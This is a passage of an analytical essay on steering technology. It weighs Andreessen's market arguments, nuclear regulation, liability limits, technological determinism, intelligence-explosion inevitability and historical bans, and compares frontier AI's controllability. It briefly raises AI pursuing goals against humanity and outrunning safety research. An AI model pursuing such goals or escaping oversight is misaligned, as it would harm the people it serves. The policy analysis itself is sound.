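Beff Jezos and bayeslord tell readers not to worry about "zombie" intelligences, which have no experiences, because they would be at a "thermodynamic/evolutionary disadvantage" to conscious ones. They suggest that consciousness appears naturally once intelligence reaches a certain scale. A commenter under *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* defends Verdon, saying that he expects no murderous AI because a world with less consciousness would have less value. But an outcome's lower value doesn't make it less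 likely.

Philosophers use "zombie" for a being that behaves exactly like a conscious one but feels nothing. A zombie would find the same fuel, win the same contracts and give off the same heat as its conscious twin, so selection would not favor either one. Conscious machines would outcompete zombies only if consciousness made a practical difference and rival machines had no other way to get the same result.

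There is some reason to think consciousness makes a difference in animals. Pain keeps them away from fire, and evolution would be less likely to produce elaborate feelings that did nothing. But engineers often achieve the same results as evolution by other means, such as aircraft that fly without flapping their wings. Chess programs beat every human player, and hardly anyone thinks they are conscious. A general intelligence might need consciousness even though a chess program does not, but the founding text gives no evidence for this.

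Even if the machines were conscious, they might be miserable. Evolution has produced much hunger, fear and pain because these help animals survive, and competition between machines might do the same. Verdon can't easily object to this, because when people at Berkeley ask him about suffering, he answers that it isn't objective from the standpoint of physics. If energy capture is what matters, a civilization without consciousness that uses the whole output of a star is as good as a happy one that does the same. Reassuring people that the machines will be conscious makes sense only if experience matters for its own sake, and the Kardashev scale doesn't measure experience.

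## Do markets guide technology better than deliberate choice?

Someone can oppose steering without a theory about the universe, because they think markets choose technologies better than governments do. The best-known recent version of this case is *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. He took the phrase "techno-capital machine" from Land and listed Land and Beff Jezos among his "patron saints". But while Land calls humanity a temporary host, Andreessen writes that the machine works for us and that people will always be the masters of technology. His case therefore depends on the claim that steering does more harm than good, and hardly at all on the claim that it is impossible.

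In *The Religion of the Engineers; and Hayek Its True Prophet* (2023), the political scientist Henry Farrell counted 113 uses of "we believe" in the manifesto and called it a credo for a religion of progress. But the manifesto also contains an argument, much of which comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek.

### Knowledge that no planner has

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) pointed out that every economy involves planning, and that the dispute is over whether one authority or many separate people should do it. He thought the answer depended on who has the relevant knowledge, and that much of this knowledge is specific to a time and place. A shipper knows which steamer is about to sail half empty, and a foreman knows which machine is idle. They can't pass this on to a ministry as statistics, because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in location and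 quality.

Prices let people coordinate without explaining their reasons to each other. Suppose a tin mine closes and the price of tin goes up. A food company switches some of its products from cans to jars, and a manufacturer finds a solder that contains less tin. Neither needs to know about the mine. Hayek compared producers watching prices to an engineer watching a set of dials.

Andreessen calls the market a "discovery machine", extending Hayek's argument from existing goods to new ones. Nobody can list an invention's uses in advance. Nvidia developed its graphics chips for video games, and in 2012 researchers in Toronto used two of its gaming cards to train the image-recognition program that set off the current AI boom. A planning board in 1999 would probably have given video game graphics very low priority.

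Like Berger's argument about homeostats, this argument is stronger against planning a whole economy than against rules for one technology. Hayek conceded that suitably chosen experts may have the best command of scientific knowledge, though he added that someone has to choose them. Whether a reactor might melt down or a virus might spread between people is largely a scientific question.

Andreessen also cites the economist William Nordhaus, who estimated that innovators keep about 2 per cent of the value they create. Andreessen concludes that innovation is a kind of philanthropy. But the same estimate shows why markets produce too little innovation. Suppose a vaccine would be worth $10 billion to the public and cost $500 million to develop. A company that could collect only 2 per cent of the value would earn $200 million, so it wouldn't develop the vaccine, and the public would miss a net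 gain of $9.5 billion. Patents let some companies keep more than the average, but the gap between what innovators earn and what the public gains is still a reason for governments to pay for research, which is a form of steering.

### Do rules protect the companies they control?

Andreessen applied his argument to AI in *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay that his investment firm, a16z, published in June 2023. He uses an old comparison with Prohibition. Baptists campaigned against alcohol because they thought it was wicked, and bootleggers quietly benefited because the ban closed their legal competitors. Andreessen says the bootleggers of AI are chief executives who want a "cartel of government-blessed AI vendors". Economists use the term regulatory capture for an industry getting control of the rules meant to restrain it.

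Rules can protect big companies from competition even if nobody intends it. If every AI developer has to pay $5 million a year for safety audits, a start-up with revenue of $100 million spends 5 per cent of it on audits, while a company with revenue of $50 billion spends 0.01 per cent. Legislators can reduce this effect by exempting small developers, but then the rules don't cover a small developer that is dangerous.

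Andreessen's own example is weaker. He says the big banks took over the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 to prevent another financial crisis, and that they are now "much, much larger". JPMorgan Chase, the largest, had assets of about $2.2 trillion at the end of 2008 and $3.9 trillion at the end of 2023. But the American economy grew slightly faster, so the bank's assets fell from about 15 per cent of GDP to 14 per cent. Some reformers wanted the big banks broken up, which didn't happen, but JPMorgan's growth isn't good evidence that the banks captured the law.

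Andreessen also fears what officials would do with their power. He expects AI to become "the control layer for everything", and he thinks rules against a few terrible outputs would grow into general censorship, as he believes happened on social media. There is some support for this fear in China, where the government has required public AI chatbots to uphold "core socialist values" since 2023.

Yet markets can also concentrate power. Andreessen writes that markets prevent monopolies, but Nvidia sells most of the graphics processors that AI needs, and a few companies already decide what the most popular chatbots will refuse to discuss. Not Boring's *AI is Oil, Not God* points out that his firm, a16z, invests in companies that would gain from open AI models, so his suspicion of other people's motives applies to his own side too.

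Capture can also make rules too weak. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) describes how electric utilities, the Atomic Energy Commission and a joint committee of Congress controlled American nuclear policy until the 1970s. New campaign groups and ambitious politicians then broke their control and brought much closer scrutiny. More public involvement remedied the capture, though according to Andreessen it also started a disaster.

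### What regulation did to nuclear power

Andreessen thinks the failure to build more nuclear plants may be Western society's most catastrophic mistake in his lifetime. He blames the precautionary principle, which in its strict form prohibits using a technology until someone has shown it is safe.

American reactors became much more expensive to build. IFP, a think tank that wants faster innovation, cites an engineering firm's estimate that the labour cost of building a plant rose by 18.7 per cent a year between 1976 and 1988. Material costs rose by 7.7 per cent a year, and general inflation was 5.5 per cent. After inflation, labour costs roughly quadrupled over the twelve years, while material costs rose by a little over a quarter. More than half of the labour cost went to professionals such as engineers, supervisors and quality inspectors. Stricter safety rules would produce this pattern,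 because they require more checking and redesign for roughly the same amount of concrete.

Jessica Lovering and colleagues found that nuclear construction costs rose rapidly in the United States, rose much more mildly in many other countries, and fell in some. Their study, *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (2016), covers 349 reactors in seven countries, 58 per cent of all those ever built. According to the Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, which presents the same study, earlier research had covered almost only the United States and France, so it could not show whether rising costs were intrinsic to nuclear power. Pielke (2026), in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, concludes that the American rise resulted from policy choices. He notes that China's nuclear output has grown by almost 800 per cent in two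 decades, from a very low base.

But these studies can't isolate the effect of regulation, because other conditions changed in the same country at about the same time. Reason's *The New Nuclear Energy Revolution* blames the rules that followed the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Yet Lovering and colleagues found that costs had already risen by 187 per cent among the 48 American reactors whose construction began between 1967 and 1972 and ended before the accident. Rules were getting stricter in those years too, so regulation may still be responsible. But utilities were also building much larger reactors and often began work before they had finished the designs. After the oil crisis of 1973, demand for electricity grew more slowly, and high interest rates made delays more expensive.

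Comparing countries does not fully solve the problem, because they differ in more than their safety rules. France built long series of similar reactors for a single state-owned utility. China's expansion of nuclear power, the fastest today, is an example of steering, because state-owned companies build the reactors to a government plan.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that usually opposes regulation, blames recent overruns at nuclear plants in the United States, France and Finland on a mixture of heavy regulation, design choices and mismanagement. It also concludes that, at recent building costs, nuclear power could not compete even if coal and gas plants paid a Pigouvian tax, meaning a tax equal to the damage their pollution does. Davis (2011), in *Prospects for Nuclear Power*, thought high construction costs made the economic case difficult even before counting the risk of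 accidents. Neither conclusion shows what reactors would have cost under lighter regulation.

The cost figures also leave out any benefits of the rules. *Uranium Triangle* examines whether closer scrutiny made American plants safer. Andreessen is probably right that rules slowed a useful technology, and the coal that power stations burned instead killed many people. But nobody has a reliable estimate of how much of the delay the rules caused, or how many accidents they prevented.

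### Harm that no company could pay for

Prices reflect only the costs that buyers or sellers have to pay. If a tin mine poisons a river, the people downstream bear the cost and the price of tin stays the same. Economists call such a cost an externality. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), Hayek gave factory smoke and deforestation as cases in which prices are not enough. Andreessen says much less about such harm. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) objected that he ignores or belittles evidence of the social and economic damage that various technologies have done.

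A Pigouvian tax can deal with smoke because officials can measure it year after year. For rare disasters, which are harder to deal with, the usual remedy is to let victims sue, so that companies have a reason to be careful. But a company can't pay out more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit deters it less when the damage could exceed its assets.

Suppose that a company with $2 billion in assets has a new product. If it launches the product now, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster that does $1 trillion of damage. If it first spends $50 million on safety, the chance falls to 1 in 10,000. Multiplying each loss by its probability gives the expected costs:

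| | Launch now | Safety work first |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of safety work | $0 | $50 million |
| Expected damage | $1,000 million | $100 million |
| Expected payment by the company | $2 million | $0.2 million |
| Total expected cost to the company | $2 million | $50.2 million |
| Total expected cost to everyone | $1,000 million | $150 million |

The safety work would save society as a whole $850 million, but the company is $48.2 million better off without it. The legal economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in 1986, and he concluded that it can justify safety rules that apply before anything goes wrong. Even a company that wanted to do the safety work might lose its customers to a rival that launched first.

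Governments could require companies to buy insurance, and insurers would then charge careless companies more. This works only for losses that insurers can cover. The world's reinsurers, which insure other insurers, have less than $1 trillion of capital in total, so they could not cover the disaster in the example. Liability would also fail if a technology killed everyone, because no one would be left to sue.

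Nuclear power shows that this problem is real. American utilities were unwilling to build reactors in the 1950s because insurers would not cover a major accident. In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act to limit the utilities' liability, and the limit for the whole industry is now about $16 billion per accident. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated the cost of the Fukushima disaster at about $190 billion. The industry that Andreessen regards as a victim of government therefore also depended on government to take over a risk that private insurers would not cover.

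Andreessen thinks existing laws already cover the harmful uses of AI, since hacking, theft and terrorism are crimes, and if a new bad use appears, he says, "we ban that use". This makes sense for fraud, where legislators can learn from the first few cases what to forbid. It works much less well for an engineered plague, because the first case could kill millions. He recognizes that prevention matters and wants defenders to use AI as well. But he rejects the idea that an AI system could itself become dangerous, arguing that it isn't alive and so can't want anything. Yet a system can pursue a target without being alive, as a guided missile does.

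Defenders of markets can reply that officials don't bear the consequences of their mistakes any more than companies do. An official who approves a drug that kills people may lose her job, but if she delays a good one, the patients it would have saved won't know to blame her. This is a good reason to expect regulators to be too cautious with ordinary products. The argument is weaker when the worst outcome would do far more damage than any company could pay for, because the market then gives companies almost no reason to be careful.

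### Who chooses the direction?

Markets might choose technologies badly even when no disaster results. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue in *Power and Progress* (2023) that there is no single path of progress for markets to discover. Engineers can design machines to replace workers or to help them do new things. Which kind gets built depends on profits, taxes, laws, and the ideas of the people with the power to decide.

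Andreessen writes that technology makes workers more productive and therefore raises their wages, and that 300 years of history prove it. Acemoglu and Johnson reply that an employer cares about how much one more worker would add, not about average output per worker. They illustrate this with an old joke about the factory of the future, which has two employees, a man and a dog. The man feeds the dog, and the dog keeps the man away from the machines. Output per worker is enormous, but the owner has no reason to hire a second man.

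Their main historical case is the Industrial Revolution in Britain. The economic historian Robert Allen calculated how output per worker and real wages (wages adjusted for prices) changed:

| Period | Output per worker | Real wages |
|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840 | +46% | +12% |
| 1840–1900 | +90% | +123% |

Acemoglu and Johnson say that the early machines mostly replaced skilled spinners and weavers, while Parliament banned trade unions and employers lengthened the working day. Later, railways and heavy engineering created many new kinds of job, and workers won the right to organize and to vote. In their account, workers shared in the gains only after both technology and politics had changed.

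The historian Gregory Clark's figures, however, show wages rising earlier and faster than the figures Allen used. Britain was also at war with France for most of the years from 1793 to 1815, bad harvests made bread expensive, and England's population roughly doubled between 1780 and 1840. Under those pressures, wages might have fallen without the factories. Even so, Allen's figures are a serious problem for Andreessen's claim, because sixty years is longer than most people's working lives, and many spinners who lost their trade in 1800 did not live to benefit from later gains such as the railways.

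A bigger difficulty in using this history as a guide is that a technology's later effects are hard to foresee. Workshops that made spinning machines helped to train the mechanics who later built locomotives. If a government had discouraged spinning machines in 1780 to protect jobs, it might have delayed the railways that created many more, a mistake of the sort Hayek would have expected.

But even when the direction of technology is left to the market, government policy influences it. Acemoglu and Johnson point out that the United States taxes labour much more heavily than equipment and software. Suppose a worker earns $50,000 a year and a machine that does the same job costs $55,000 a year. If taxes add 25 per cent to the wage and 5 per cent to the cost of the machine, the employer pays $62,500 for the worker or $57,750 for the machine. The employer buys the machine, although the worker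 was cheaper before tax. Removing this bias is one of the safer ways to change the direction of technology, because Congress can do it without predicting any invention.

### The economic alignment problem

In AI research, alignment means making an AI system act in accordance with human intentions and values. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* that the economy has to be aligned first. They support post-growth economics, under which rich countries would stop pursuing GDP and aim instead to give everyone enough within environmental limits. Their main worry about effective accelerationism is its "blind faith in markets" to guide technology.

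O'Neill and colleagues criticize markets for giving people influence in proportion to what they can pay, and for responding to wants that advertising helps to create. They also doubt that efficiency gains will reduce the use of resources. They therefore expect AI companies to put profit and speed ahead of safety.

Their most dramatic claim is that building highly capable AI in an economy devoted to endless growth would teach the AI to pursue growth as a goal, perhaps at humanity's expense. They have no experiment to support this, and a developer that wants profit doesn't automatically produce software that pursues profit. The more plausible danger is that a company in a hurry will release a system whose goals it hasn't checked.

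They propose that democratic bodies should govern AI as a shared resource, and that AI laboratories should become non-profit or join an international institution like CERN. They would prioritize AI tools that people use for specific problems over systems that act on their own. Changing ownership might achieve less than they hope. OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015 but set up a profit-making arm in 2019 because it needed more money for computing than donors would give.

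O'Neill and colleagues also suggest that advanced AI could revive central planning, because the amount of calculation would no longer be an obstacle. This answers only part of Hayek's argument. He also thought the knowledge planners need never exists in one place. A factory manager who expects planners to raise her targets has a reason to hide spare capacity from them, however fast their computers are. People also often don't know how much they want a new product until they try it. An AI system could collect far more information than a ministry could in 1945, but companies would use AI too, which would make the economy harder to predict.

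Their proposal for caps on resources is more practical. A government could, for example, limit the total energy that data centres use without deciding what anyone computes. The United States did something similar in 1990 to reduce acid rain. Congress limited total sulphur dioxide from power plants to about 9 million tons a year, roughly half the 1980 level, and let the owners trade permits. The owners used their local knowledge to find the cheapest way to meet the limit. Some installed scrubbers, and others bought low-sulphur coal, which had become cheap to move by rail.

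### Acting too early or too late

Congress already knew what acid rain did to lakes and forests, but legislators usually know much less about the effects of a new technology. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know what effects it will have. By the time they find out, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

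A government could have restricted cars in 1900 with little trouble, for example, but nobody then foresaw the suburbs they would create or their effect on the climate. By 1970 millions of people lived in places where they couldn't get to work or buy food without a car.

Each side in the dispute over steering tends to emphasize one half of the dilemma. Opponents of regulation say that rules written before anyone understands a technology will forbid the wrong things, so governments should wait for a definite harm and ban that, as Andreessen recommends. Supporters of early control emphasize that society later comes to depend on the technology. O'Neill and colleagues, for instance, cite the economist Thorstein Veblen's observation that technology changes faster than institutions do, and want new institutions before AI goes much further.

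Collingridge did not think better forecasting would solve the problem, so he advised people to assume they would make mistakes and to choose technologies whose faults they could discover quickly and correct cheaply. Suppose an electricity company expects to need another 1,000 megawatts in ten years. It could order one large reactor that takes ten years to build, or build a 100-megawatt plant each year. If demand grows only half as fast as expected, it can stop after five small plants. If it ordered the reactor, it will have twice the new capacity it needs, as many American utilities discovered in the 1970s. The small plants may be the better choice even if their electricity costs slightly more.

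Markets are often good at this kind of trial and error, as Verdon's argument about variety suggests. But a company can profit by making its decisions hard to reverse. It may design products that lock customers in, or expand so quickly that governments don't dare to interfere. Regulations can be hard to reverse too, so Collingridge's advice favours laws that expire unless legislators renew them.

With AI, keeping decisions reversible can conflict with spreading power widely. A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it if something goes wrong. If the company publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can keep a copy and nobody can recall every copy. Andreessen supports open-source AI partly because it stops a few companies and governments from controlling the technology. But an open release can't be undone, so the case for it is much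 stronger for models whose worst possible effects are limited.

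## Is the path of technology fixed in advance?

Collingridge advised people to choose technologies whose faults they could easily correct, which assumes that they have a choice. Technological determinists doubt this, because they hold that technology shapes society and develops along a path largely independent of human decisions.

The founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all human work, give the most explicit recent version of this view. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) say they think humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order, whatever anyone chooses now. They compare humanity to a stream flowing into a valley, where banning some technologies and promoting others puts up barriers that only delay the water.

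Land reached a similar conclusion from a theory of feedback, but the founders of Mechanize argue mainly from the history of invention.

### Inventions that arrive twice

Every invention depends on earlier ones. Nobody could build a telescope before someone had learned to grind lenses. Barnett and colleagues call these dependencies a tech tree, a term from strategy games, and they say people discover the tree rather than design it. Their evidence is that several people often make the same invention soon after it becomes possible. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the method that still produces the world's aluminium. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. The sociologist Robert Merton thought multiple discoveries were normal in science, and that discoveries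 made only once needed a special explanation.

Multiple discovery shows that an invention doesn't depend on any particular inventor, but it is much weaker evidence that the invention was bound to happen. Suppose that ten teams are working on a problem and each has a 30 per cent chance of solving it within ten years. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97 per cent. If one team gives up, the chance falls only to 96 per cent. But if all ten work under a rule that cuts each team's chance to 3 per cent, it falls to 26 per cent. After 50 years under the same rule it would be 78 per cent, so a rule that works well for a decade may only postpone the invention.

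Hall, Héroult, Bell and Gray worked under no such rule. They lived in industrial countries that rewarded inventors with patents, and nobody was trying to stop them.

Some inventions also arrive very late. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas collected examples in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). People wove for about five thousand years before the flying shuttle, which carries thread quickly across the loom, appeared in 1733. For centuries, English investors avoided mechanized sawmills because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them.

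With AI, the evidence for a narrow window is better. Barnett and colleagues estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later. Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, explained in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that researchers had the main ideas behind neural networks long before computers were cheap enough to make them useful. Once computing is cheap, any doctoral student can experiment, so someone is likely to make the breakthrough soon. This makes it hard to hold back an idea while computers get cheaper, but it suggests that controlling the supply of computers might work better.

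### Civilizations that never met

When Hernán Cortés arrived in Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had been developing separately for over 10,000 years. Barnett and colleagues point out that both societies had irrigation, rectangular street grids, currency, hereditary nobles and professional armies. They conclude that a society's problems often have only one efficient solution.

The differences mattered at least as much. The Aztecs had no steel, guns or ocean-going ships. They might have developed all of these eventually, but Cortés and his local allies, helped by smallpox, destroyed their empire within two years. Even if two civilizations are on the same path, one can be far enough ahead to conquer the other.

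Maas thinks the argument is also partly circular. In a later essay, *No True Scotland*, he observes that people tend to recognize a civilization by its monuments, roads and standing army. If a society needs those things to count as a civilization, every civilization will have them. Cahokia, in what is now Illinois, was a complex and powerful society without any writing. In the second century the Kushan people built wooden towers at least 400 feet tall near modern Peshawar, but lightning eventually burned them down. Archaeologists find stone much more often than wood, so the record probably makes ancient societies look more alike than they were.

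### How competition can choose a technology that nobody wants

Determinists need to explain what makes everyone follow the same path, since people make all the decisions. Dafoe, then an academic political scientist, proposed a mechanism in a 2015 article. He explains it at length in the 80,000 Hours interview.

He begins by separating several ideas that people call determinism. Designers can build political aims into a technology, as the planners of Paris did with straight boulevards that helped cavalry reach rioters. Large systems can gain momentum, as when people build their suburbs around the car and then find it hard to live without one. New inventions may have so many unintended effects that events follow no plan or pattern. These ideas are compatible with a good deal of human choice, at least early on. The strong form of determinism is that technology as a whole has a direction, whatever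 people want.

Most historians who study particular inventions reject the strong form of technological determinism. They find people with rival ideas and interests rather than an abstract force called technology. Dafoe thinks these historians are right about the details but miss patterns that appear only over centuries. He compares them to scientists who explain ripples by the wind and laugh at a colleague who says the Moon moves the sea.

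Dafoe's equivalent of the Moon's gravity is military and economic competition, which he says "forces us through" the door that technology opens. When one group adopts a technology that makes it richer or stronger, its rivals can copy it or fall behind and risk losing trade, territory or independence. Eventually every surviving group has the technology, even if all of them would have preferred a world without it. This is the logic of Scott Alexander's fish farms applied to whole countries.

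Japan is Dafoe's main example. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603 to 1868, gathered the country's gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns. Dafoe exaggerates when he says that Japan lost the technology, because many villagers kept guns to protect their crops from animals. But Japan did fall far behind Europe in weapons. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy arrived with steamships and demanded that Japan open its ports. Within 15 years the shogunate had fallen, and the new government set out to learn everything it could about Western industry.

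More systematic work also supports the mechanism. In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad argue that countries adopt new technology faster when competition between states is stronger, because their leaders fear attack or coercion.

The Japanese case also shows that the mechanism is weak when a country faces little outside threat. The sea protected Japan, and for two centuries no stronger power seriously tried to force its way in. Dafoe agrees that military competition has declined in the modern era, though he thinks fear of falling behind a rival still influences governments.

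The size of the advantage matters too. If a country without some technology grows at 2 per cent a year and a rival that uses it grows at 2.1 per cent, the rival's relative size increases by only about 10 per cent in a century. A government could resist the technology for generations with little effect on the country's relative position. If the technology raises the rival's growth to 10 per cent, the rival more than doubles its relative size in ten years. So the mechanism is strong for technologies with large and rapid benefits, and weak for most others.

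Competition also stops forcing competitors to pursue a technology if they agree not to and can check that the others are complying. Dafoe's mechanism allows for such agreements but explains why they are hard to keep. Each country gains by cheating if the technology is useful and cheating is easy to hide.

### If an intelligence explosion is possible, will it happen?

The economist Noah Smith makes a similar argument about an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems become better at improving AI and so improve faster and faster. On his blog, Noahpinion, he argues that if such an explosion is possible, it will happen, and people can do little about how it turns out. He was responding to calls in 2026 to "pace the frontier", or slow the development of the most capable models.

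Smith doesn't claim to know whether an explosion is possible. That depends on whether AI gets better at finding ideas faster than new ideas become harder to find. The technologist Ramez Naam, who wrote a guest post for Smith, argues that one is not imminent, partly because AI research has diminishing returns. METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of a recent acceleration in progress at the AI developer Anthropic, though its report relies on data that are not public.

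Suppose AI can start an explosion once it reaches some level of capability. If developers would otherwise reach that level in 2032, halving the speed of progress would delay it until about 2037. Smith calls this "small potatoes" for anyone who expects a catastrophe. Only a complete halt would prevent the explosion, and he agrees with the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge that a halt is impossible. Vinge wrote in 1993 that each advance in automation gave such a large competitive advantage that a country that banned it would only ensure that someone else got there first. Smith adds that AI safety research could not keep up with an explosion once it had begun.

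A country gains nothing by winning a race to build a machine that destroys it, so if governments were certain which level of capability was dangerous, they would all have a reason to stop just below it. Vinge's argument therefore also depends on nobody knowing where that level is. Each improvement before it makes the developer richer or stronger, so each looks worth making, including the one that reaches the dangerous level.

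Smith's view of delay assumes that an explosion would go equally badly whenever it began. Researchers could use five extra years to learn how to give an AI the goals they intend, and governments could use them to secure the laboratories or negotiate. His point that safety research would fall behind during an explosion doesn't apply to work finished beforehand. An AI's starting goals might influence what it later became, unless Land is right that all minds converge on intelligence for its own sake. But if nobody can solve the problem in five years, Smith is right that the delay would only postpone the explosion.

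### What happened when people held technologies back

Barnett and colleagues accept that countries can restrain a technology if an alternative works about as well for nearly the same price. They therefore reject civil nuclear power as a test case, since coal and gas also generate electricity, and instead propose nuclear weapons, which have no close substitute.

The history of nuclear weapons gives mixed evidence on whether the path of technology is fixed. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today. Maas counts between about 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that governments started or considered, and writes in Verfassungsblog that they abandoned most of them. Sweden stopped in the 1960s, and South Africa dismantled six finished bombs around 1990. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 helped, as did inspections,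 American pressure, and American promises to defend allies that went without the bomb. Restraint may have made some countries less safe. Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory in the 1990s, though it had never had full control of them, and Russia later invaded it.

None of this stopped the United States and the Soviet Union from building tens of thousands of warheads. The inevitability argument accounts well for the bomb's existence but poorly for the number of countries that have it.

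The history of biological weapons shows the risk of agreements that nobody can check. President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned development and stockpiling but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its own programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992. The United States lost little by its restraint, because it had nuclear weapons and germs are hard to aim, but a treaty without inspections would be much more dangerous if cheating could win a war.

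Civil nuclear power shows that a delay can have lasting effects. Italians voted against it in a 1987 referendum, the country's last reactors closed in 1990, and voters rejected its return in 2011. Germany closed its last three reactors in 2023. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, estimates in its list *Incentivized technologies not pursued* that such decisions cause the loss of $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year.

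AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* also argues that new technologies usually get cheaper as people build more of them, so preventing construction keeps the price high. If each doubling of the number of reactors cut the cost of the next one by 10 per cent, a reactor would cost 73 per cent of the original price after three doublings, but 90 per cent if protests stopped construction after the first. Meanwhile, solar panels became about 90 per cent cheaper in the 2010s. A country that is ready to return to nuclear power may therefore want less of it than before, rather than building all the reactors it had put off. But China has kept building reactors, so the technology itself survives.

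Supersonic airliners faced opposition, but they were also commercially weak. Congress stopped funding an American one in 1971, and two years later the government banned civil supersonic flight over land because of the noise. Concorde entered service in 1976 and cut the time of an Atlantic crossing roughly in half, but it burned several times as much fuel per passenger as a jumbo jet. Only 14 Concordes flew for airlines, and the last retired in 2003. In June 2025 President Trump ordered regulators to lift the American ban. The ban had lasted half a century, but passengers' unwillingness to pay for speed did at least as much as the law to hold back supersonic travel.

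The most successful restraint was on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 two chemists warned that these gases could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, and the rich countries ended nearly all production by 1996. Poorer countries followed by 2010, with several billion dollars in aid. A few companies made most of the world's supply, and the largest, DuPont, expected to profit from replacements. Anyone with the right instruments could also check compliance by sampling the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas had risen again. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell. The first replacements warmed the climate, so governments agreed to limit some of those too.

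Barnett and colleagues find human reproductive cloning the hardest example to answer. Scientists announced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, in 1997. Dozens of countries then banned the cloning of people, and nearly 30 years later no one has confirmed a case, although Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018. Societies gave up little by holding back, because couples who could not conceive had other ways to become parents. Barnett and colleagues concede that cloning looks like a counterexample, but reply that a generation is too short a test because cloning would take decades or even centuries to give a country much advantage.

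They may be right about cloning, but by their reasoning no ban could count as evidence against them. They can treat a failed ban as confirmation and say of a lasting one that the technology just hasn't arrived yet. To make the claim testable, they would have to say how long a ban must last to prove them wrong. A delay of 30 years, though short in the history of civilization, is a large part of the life of someone whose job or safety depends on it.

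Rules on altering human embryos were easier to break. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited. A court sentenced him to three years in prison, and no industry followed his example.

### Restraint when a lot of money is at stake

Several of these cases involve technologies that few people badly wanted. AI Impacts looked for more tempting technologies, and studied nuclear power, geoengineering, and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers.

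Geoengineering means changing the climate on purpose, for example by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates that this would cost $1 billion to $10 billion a year and bring global benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. Large countries do not do it because too little research exists to show that it is safe. The research is missing largely because most climate scientists oppose it and campaigners have stopped some experiments. This restraint came from a professional norm and did not need a treaty, but it was fragile. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo in 2006, the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold in two years.

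Deliberately infecting trial volunteers might have brought Covid vaccines into use more than a month sooner. Pharmaceutical companies ran conventional trials instead, partly because ethics committees have the same reason for caution as officials who approve drugs. AI Impacts estimates the loss at more than 100,000 lives and at least $1 trillion.

These estimates are very rough, and large benefits to the world don't always give any one company or country much incentive to act. Pfizer would have earned little more by saving people a month earlier, since it could already sell every dose it made. AI Impacts considers this mismatch the biggest reason to doubt its own cases. It matters less for geoengineering, because a single large country might gain tens of billions of dollars a year, more than the whole project would cost.

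### How AI compares

Restraint was easier in these cases because outsiders could check what others were doing, few producers were involved, a substitute was available, or the technology had little military or commercial value.

| Technology | Easy to check? | Few producers? | Good substitutes? | Little military or commercial value? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Mostly | Yes | No, except an ally's protection | No | Nine states have them, not dozens |
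| Civil nuclear power | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Some countries gave it up |
| Biological weapons | No | No | Yes, for nuclear powers | In part | One superpower stopped and the other cheated |
| Human cloning | In part | Yes, at first | Yes | Yes | No confirmed case |
| Supersonic airliners | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, so far | No service since 2003 |
| CFCs | Yes | Yes | Yes, within a few years | No | Production almost ended |
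| Frontier AI | In part | Chips, yes; models, less so | Few | No | Undecided |

AI looks easiest to control through its hardware. Nvidia dominates the market for the graphics processors used for AI, TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced ones, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print their finest circuits. Large data centres also use so much electricity that they are hard to hide. In these respects frontier AI resembles enriched uranium, which a country can make only in plants that are easy to spot.

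But inspectors who found a data centre would still have to learn what it was used for. AI Impacts notes that a building where a company trains an AI model may look just like one where it updates a search engine. To tell them apart, inspectors would need access to the chips or the company's records, which governments and developers have reasons to refuse.

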